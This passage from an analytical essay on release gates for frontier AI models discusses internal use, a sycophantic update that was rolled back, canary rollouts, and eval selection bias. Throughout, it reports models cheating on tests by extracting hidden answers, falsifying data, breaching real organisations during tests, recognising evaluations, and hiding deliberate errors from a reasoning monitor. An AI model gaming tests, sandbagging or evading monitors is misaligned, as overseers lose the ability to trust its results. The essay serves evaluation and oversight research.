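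Anthropic's account of the window also gives no conditions for withdrawing the model from staff and no deadline for a fuller evaluation to confirm the decision, both of which a provisional release would include. Anthropic did monitor internal use and changed the training several times in response to what it found. It judged the risk manageable and the model very valuable to its staff. But it admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave staff access, and calls this kind of surprise a concerning precedent.

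### What later system cards show

The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026, has no section on a 24-hour window. Anthropic may still have used one, but outsiders can't tell from the card how long the tests lasted or what the results were before staff got access.

Anthropic used real Anthropic code and working test computers in the alignment audit of Mythos 5, and the model seemed to have difficulty distinguishing the tests from real use. This setup is close to one of the changes Anthropic had planned, but it doesn't show that the tests took place before internal use.

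Anthropic staff again used early snapshots of Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Anthropic monitored most of this internal activity and found the model getting around restrictions to complete a task in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one unusual incident, several copies of the model accidentally shared a workspace and began shutting down one another's programs. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance on tests, openly malicious actions or long-term deception. Overall, it thought Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview.

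For some questions, internal use had become a central part of the full evaluation. METR ran a snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to answer confidently. Anthropic based its own conclusion mainly on its staff's daily work with the model. That evidence can inform a public release, but it arrives too late for the decision to let staff use the model.

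Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions. The review described the draft as fair, but noted that it covered the model as released and left out some problems that Anthropic had fixed during development. As with Mythos Preview, readers therefore learn less about the versions that staff used first. An AI model's review of its own developer's report is weak evidence, and Anthropic thought this review's tone was slightly too positive.

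### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A provisional release can also go wrong when users like the faulty version. OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, which meant that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

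OpenAI's update got generally good results in offline evaluations, which run before any user sees the model, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague concerns. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

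OpenAI thinks several changes that looked useful separately may have caused the problem together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal this because they also relied partly on what users liked, and people often like answers that agree with them.

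OpenAI watched early use for two days and had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Detection and withdrawal were fast compared with many evaluations, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a very large number of people used the faulty version in those few days.

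The temporary fix was valuable because it took effect before the full rollback. A developer can prepare a similar fix before a release, such as stricter instructions or a filter that it can switch on within minutes. The slower rollback can then remove the underlying fault.

OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality, even if A/B results looked good. When it couldn't measure these problems perfectly, it would rely on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals". It also planned to add sycophancy tests and an early testing phase that users could opt into to give feedback. The system card for GPT-5, released that August, included a sycophancy test.

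OpenAI's later decisions are only partial evidence that it follows the rule on blocking launches. It treated behaviour as a reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but it based that decision on completed tests. When it paused the model for long tasks, it came closer to acting on qualitative signals, although staff were already using that model. Neither case shows OpenAI blocking a launch because experts were uneasy while the numbers looked good, which was the choice it faced with GPT-4o.

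### How ordinary software companies do it

Software companies routinely release provisional versions. They typically run a small test set on every change and a longer one overnight, then send a small share of real traffic to the new version. If errors rise above a set limit, software automatically restores the old version.

*Developing GitLab Duo* (2024) describes how GitLab tests changes to its AI coding assistant. Developers try changes on a small, targeted set of prompts and use daily runs on a larger set to check that an improvement in one place hasn't caused a problem elsewhere. They get results from the small set while they are still working on the change, and by the next day the larger set shows some of the problems the small set missed.

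Facebook described its release stages in *Rapid release at massive scale* (2017). Changes that passed automated tests went first to employees, then to 2% of the company's production systems, and finally to all of them. Alerts could block the release at the employee stage, and staff had an emergency stop button. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) calls the small first group a *canary* and shows how it limits damage. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic, it causes only 1% of all requests to fail.

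The size of the canary determines how quickly it can detect a problem. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and sends 2% of them, or 20,000, to a new version, with an equal number going to the old version for comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%, each version needs about 7,700 requests, which takes less than half a day. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000 takes about 784,000 requests per version, or 39 days. An automatic rollback based on one day of data would therefore probably catch the rise in the common failure but miss the rise in the rare one.

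Some changes need human judgement even when the measurements are good enough. *Designing Experimentation Guardrails* (Airbnb, 2021) describes automatic checks for experiments that might damage one important measure, such as revenue, while improving another. The checks flagged about 25 experiments a month for review. Airbnb stopped about five and launched the other 20 after discussion. Because the fast signal only triggered a review, a false alarm usually led only to a discussion and some extra analysis.

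Early release works best when failures are frequent, software can count them, and restoring the old version repairs most of the damage. Crashes and slow pages meet these conditions. The GPT-4o update had small-scale user tests and a working rollback, but its sycophancy improved its results on the main measurements. With Mythos Preview, some of the worst behaviours were too rare for a small trial to find reliably.

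### When a provisional release is unsuitable

A developer should not publish a model's weights provisionally, because it can't withdraw copies that other people have made. It can offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights after the full evaluation. But it won't learn from use on those servers what happens when people remove the safeguards.

Provisional release is also unsuitable when serious harm can happen before anyone detects it. Monitoring can help identify a user who has obtained working instructions for a biological weapon, but that user could still act on them. For such dangers, the developer has to block the function until the evaluation is complete. Anthropic partly does this by sending Fable 5's riskier requests to an older model.

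A third problem is giving an internal agent broad access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview worked throughout the company on research, model training and security, often with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things Anthropic was assessing, such as tampering with safety research or the training data of later models. Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out any of these dangers based on limited access alone. It rated the overall risk very low, but admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes that would be unacceptable for more capable models.

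Withdrawing such an agent doesn't undo its work. If it has written faulty code or altered training data, the fault remains until someone finds it. To reverse the decision properly, the developer needs a record of everything the agent changed and a way to restore earlier versions. Otherwise t_r, the time to withdraw, covers only the minutes needed to switch off the model, not the weeks needed to check its work.

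Detection can also be slow inside a company that monitors its models. A set-up mistake in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests connected models to the open internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking and broke into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the tests back to April. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. He therefore questions its confidence that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. Monitoring may work better in ordinary staff use than it did in these tests, but the case shows that an agent's activity can go unexamined for months. Anthropic has agreed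 to an investigation by METR lasting at least eight weeks.

A model that never leaves the company poses another difficulty, because no launch date forces a final decision. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it had no current plans to release the model externally. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can start using such a model before the company publishes its analysis.

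The strongest argument for early internal use is that it reveals problems that tests miss, as it did with Mythos Preview. A developer can get much of that benefit without giving the agent broad access on the second day. Staff could first use the agent on copies of real projects, with no working passwords or internet access. After a set number of sessions without a serious incident, the agent could make changes that a person approves and can reverse. Anthropic similarly urged its outside partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to undo.

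## How a reliable signal stops being reliable

A fast signal can predict the full evaluation's result well when a developer adopts it but poorly a year later. The decline comes partly from how developers use the signal and partly from changes in the models.

### Picking the highest score

Developers usually compare several checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. Every score includes some luck, so the highest score probably overstates how good that checkpoint is.

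Suppose a company's checkpoints have true scores on a safety test that average 70, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Measurement error also has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Half of the variance in the measured scores comes from real differences between checkpoints, so on average only half of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead over the average is real.

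| Checkpoints compared | Average measured score of the winner | Average true score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| 20 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| 100 | 77.1 | 73.5 |

If the company requires a score of 75 for release, a single checkpoint has about a 4% chance of passing. The highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints has about a 54% chance, although fewer than 1% of checkpoints have a true score that high. The gap between measured and true scores is worse late in training, when neighbouring checkpoints barely differ. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 20 would average a measured score of 73.8 and a true score of 70.2.

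The company can remove this error by testing the winner again on new questions and using only the second score. But a second test doesn't help if the scoring method gives higher marks for the wrong thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a test of health advice, without being more useful. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, Sol was slightly ahead, at 57.0 to 56.5. A developer choosing between the two by unadjusted score would have picked GPT-5.5.

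Training a model on a proxy can do more damage than using the proxy to choose between models, because training can produce a model that exploits the proxy's flaws. Developers therefore try to keep some tests separate from training. OpenAI wrote half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. It also built two of its alignment tests after Astra's training had ended. In one, the model meets a barrier such as a denied access request. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Anthropic tested the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview with different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios from those it used in training.

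This separation can weaken even if nobody trains on the test. Staff who keep only the training changes that improve the test result are still optimising for the test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* describes a related problem with release limits. In its support-agent example, a change right at the limit carries a 10% risk, while the average across all shipped changes is only about 5%. If a team keeps revising each change until it barely passes, most of its releases will carry a risk close to 10%.

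### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that a model saw a test's questions or answers during training. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks by itself and remembers the answers to half of the whole test, it will score about 80%. Saturation means that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show which of the strong models is better.

ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, may have had both problems. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, according to OpenAI. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. Recalling known flaws is useful to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence that Astra could exploit an unfamiliar one. Because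 Astra had the maximum score, a later model could not have scored higher even if it was better.

Astra still scored higher than Sol on the replacement test, which OpenAI built from 20 recent browser flaws. Socket reports that these flaws became public after the cutoff date of Astra's training data, so memory is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test, which it could not have remembered.

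However, a test with 20 flaws to exploit can reliably detect only large differences. If one model exploited 12 of them and another exploited 6, the gap would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29. OpenAI also had results from ExploitGym, an older test that was far from saturated, where Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and Sol 30.3%. But that test also uses known flaws, so both models could have scored higher by remembering them.

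When a developer replaces a test, the limit they chose for the old one doesn't carry over, and nobody knows yet how well the new scores predict the full evaluation. The developer can partly solve this by running the new test on older models that have already had a full evaluation.

A test can start to saturate at scores far below 100%. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching its noise ceiling, the level above which score differences mostly reflect errors in the test, even though Astra's adjusted score was only 58.3. Astra led Sol by 1.3 points on HealthBench, but by 4.2 points on the newer HealthBench Professional. In OpenAI's experience, gains on HealthBench Professional also predict gains on other tests that it keeps separate much better than gains on HealthBench do.

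A near-perfect safety score may only mean that the attacks in the test are too weak. In OpenAI's test of hidden instructions in web pages and files, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions and estimated a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. Its estimate for Sol was 27.0%, so the harder test could still show that Astra was more resistant than Sol but remained vulnerable.

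### When a model cheats on the test

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

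The result depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, counting cheating as success raised the estimate by almost 40%. Seven months later, doing the same for Sol raised its estimate more than twentyfold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's lower estimate, 11.3 hours, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The counting rule therefore determines whether Sol looks ordinary or by far the strongest model METR has tested.

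Each rule for scoring cheating has a bias. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may be unable to do. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

A release gate should compare its limit with the whole range of estimates and their intervals. Suppose the limit for stronger safeguards is again 16 hours. The most favourable counting rule gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, which is below the limit, but the interval extends to 40 hours, so the model still doesn't pass. The developer should hold or restrict it and order more tests. If the limit were 4 hours, every estimate and interval would be above it, and the developer could apply the safeguards without choosing a counting rule.

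OpenAI uses the cautious count for a similar problem in biology. Astra scored 63.3% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and a user who got past the refusals might have received correct answers. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. For a gate on dangerous abilities, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, though it causes more false holds.

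When a model cheats, the cautious count can be too high to be useful. It is better to fix the faults in the test and rerun the affected tasks, or to have people score a few long projects by hand. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That conclusion is reasonable, but a trend is a poor way to detect a sudden jump, and the scores came from Sol's developer.

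Cheating is also evidence about a model's behaviour, so the developer should pass records of it to the people who assess alignment. METR was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra is a later model, and it misbehaved much less in a test that planted a forbidden shortcut beside very hard hacking tasks. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. This could mean that Astra is better behaved, or that it recognised the test.

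### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test predicts how a model will behave in ordinary use only if the model acts much the same in both settings. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognised when it was being tested, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short, plain-language descriptions. It left out scenarios that openly mentioned testing. The descriptions showed signs of recognition in about 29% of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests. They showed these signs in 7.6% of the model's individual turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. In most of these turns, the model's written output didn't mention a test, so a reviewer who read only the text would have missed them.

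For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 real coding sessions by its staff. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed signs that the model suspected a test, so it could often tell the tests from ordinary work. But coding sessions rarely involve high-stakes work, and Anthropic notes that the model might mistake such work for a test more often.

Anthropic also weakened the internal patterns linked to recognising a test and ran the behavioural tests again. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception of users rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Random changes to the model's internal activity had smaller effects, so disturbing that activity alone probably didn't cause the increase.

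The ordinary tests therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was. Even when its ability to recognise tests was weakened, it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. That comparison favours the older models, because Anthropic didn't do the same to them, and their rates of misbehaviour might also have risen if it had.

Several things remain uncertain. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, with slightly different scenarios. Its second method for detecting test recognition agreed only weakly with the first. Anthropic had not used the first method on earlier models, so we can't tell from the 29% whether the problem is growing.

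The newest comparable figures, for Astra, do suggest growth, but they count only what the model writes in its reasoning:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Apollo Research's deception tests, second-highest reasoning setting | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Apollo Research's deception tests, highest reasoning setting | 50.6% | No figure |

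In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to run the tests.

OpenAI checked whether Astra did well in the coding simulation because it recognized that it was being tested. Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks, and 57% fewer across the tasks in which neither model had written about being in a test. Written awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the difference, though unwritten awareness still could. In Mythos Preview, most of the awareness was unwritten.

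The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated security exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment and often noted in its reasoning that the setting might not be real. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the exercises exaggerate the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their limits. The institute was still studying how much this belief affects Astra's behavior.

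A capability test also becomes less reliable if a model can deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI instructed Astra to lower its score on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but almost all of Sol's. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate errors when told to, but is not evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, a low score alone is now a weaker reason to clear a model like Astra.

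If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded or monitored, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like a contaminated one. Developers can make such reasoning less likely by building tests from real work, and they can measure how realistic those tests are. In OpenAI's coding simulation, an AI judge saw a simulated session beside the real one and mistook the simulated one for real 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would score 50%. After release, developers can compare the test results with monitored use, which doesn't depend on the model failing to recognise a test.

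### When nobody checks the systems that pass

A developer can find all these problems more easily if it keeps comparing the fast signal with full results. But the gate can end that comparison if nobody fully evaluates the systems that pass, as happens when deep dives are ordered only for high scores.

Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*. A bank has the same difficulty when it judges its lending rules. It learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can count its bad loans but can't tell how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

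Schultzberg shows how serious the gap can be for a gate that ships product changes without an A/B test. In his support-agent example, the team runs A/B tests only on changes that move the eval score by between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. It can use those results to estimate how the eval relates to the outcome, but it can't check the assumption that the same relationship holds above 2.9. Schultzberg proves that any failure rate among the shipped changes, from 0% to 100%, is compatible with the data the team collects.

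His gate is at least based on a recorded score. When people also use information they don't record, even the basic relationship can be impossible to estimate, because the cases they test may differ in unknown ways from the cases they don't. Decisions about frontier models are closer to this harder situation. For instance, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs expert opinion and the reliability of the tests along with the scores.

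Schultzberg's remedy is the *randomised audit*, a full evaluation of a random sample of cases the gate has decided. The sample must be random because staff might otherwise choose the systems they suspect or the ones that are easiest to test. Either choice would give a misleading error rate for the rest.

He tested the idea in a simulation in which developers learned to raise the eval score without helping users. Halfway through, large gains on the eval began to make the outcome worse. The share of shipped changes that failed to help users rose from about 6% to 31%, although the gate was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. Monitoring only the remaining A/B tests detected the change in 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of the shipped changes detected it in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half decision periods, or roughly 27 audits at about 19 shipped changes per period. The team then went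 back to testing every change, which cut harmful releases from 59 per run to 23.

### How many audits a developer needs

A smaller decline takes far more audits to detect. Suppose 5% of the systems that pass a gate are false passes, and the developer wants to notice if the share rises to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A standard approximation gives the number of audits as

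n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 149

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The two square roots measure how much the results vary by chance before and after the rise. In 150 audits, the developer would expect 7 or 8 false passes at the old rate and 15 at the new one. The calculation assumes the developer looks at the results once, at the end. To check after every audit, it needs an always-valid test and usually more audits.

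A company that releases one model a month and audits every release would need more than 12 years to complete 150 audits. If each full evaluation took one team three weeks, the audits would take almost nine team-years of work. The models and fast tests would change many times over those 12 years, so the early audits would provide little evidence about the current gate.

The company could collect results faster by also auditing checkpoints. One a week would produce 150 results in about three years. But checkpoints from the same training run share most of their strengths and faults, so 150 checkpoints provide less information than 150 separate models. Six companies that each released a model every month could reach 150 results in about two years by sharing them. But the companies use different tests and limits, and combining results from different kinds of systems can hide a gate that works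 badly for one kind of system.

A few audits can still reveal a collapse in the signal's reliability, but they would probably miss a small rise in false passes. For example, the developer could audit five passes and raise an alarm if two or more were false. The chance of an alarm would be about 2% if the false-pass rate were still 5%, 8% if it had risen to 10%, and 81% if it had risen to 50%. Even a year of monthly audits with no false passes would be weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

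A frontier developer has so few releases that it should audit all of its passes if it can. The audit can run after release, so it need not delay anyone, and the developer can still restrict the model if the result is bad. The audit should also record how far each system was from the limit, because results that move steadily closer to it can give a warning before the first false pass. Auditing some of the holds would show how many safe systems the gate restricts, including models still under a precautionary rating that nobody has resolved.
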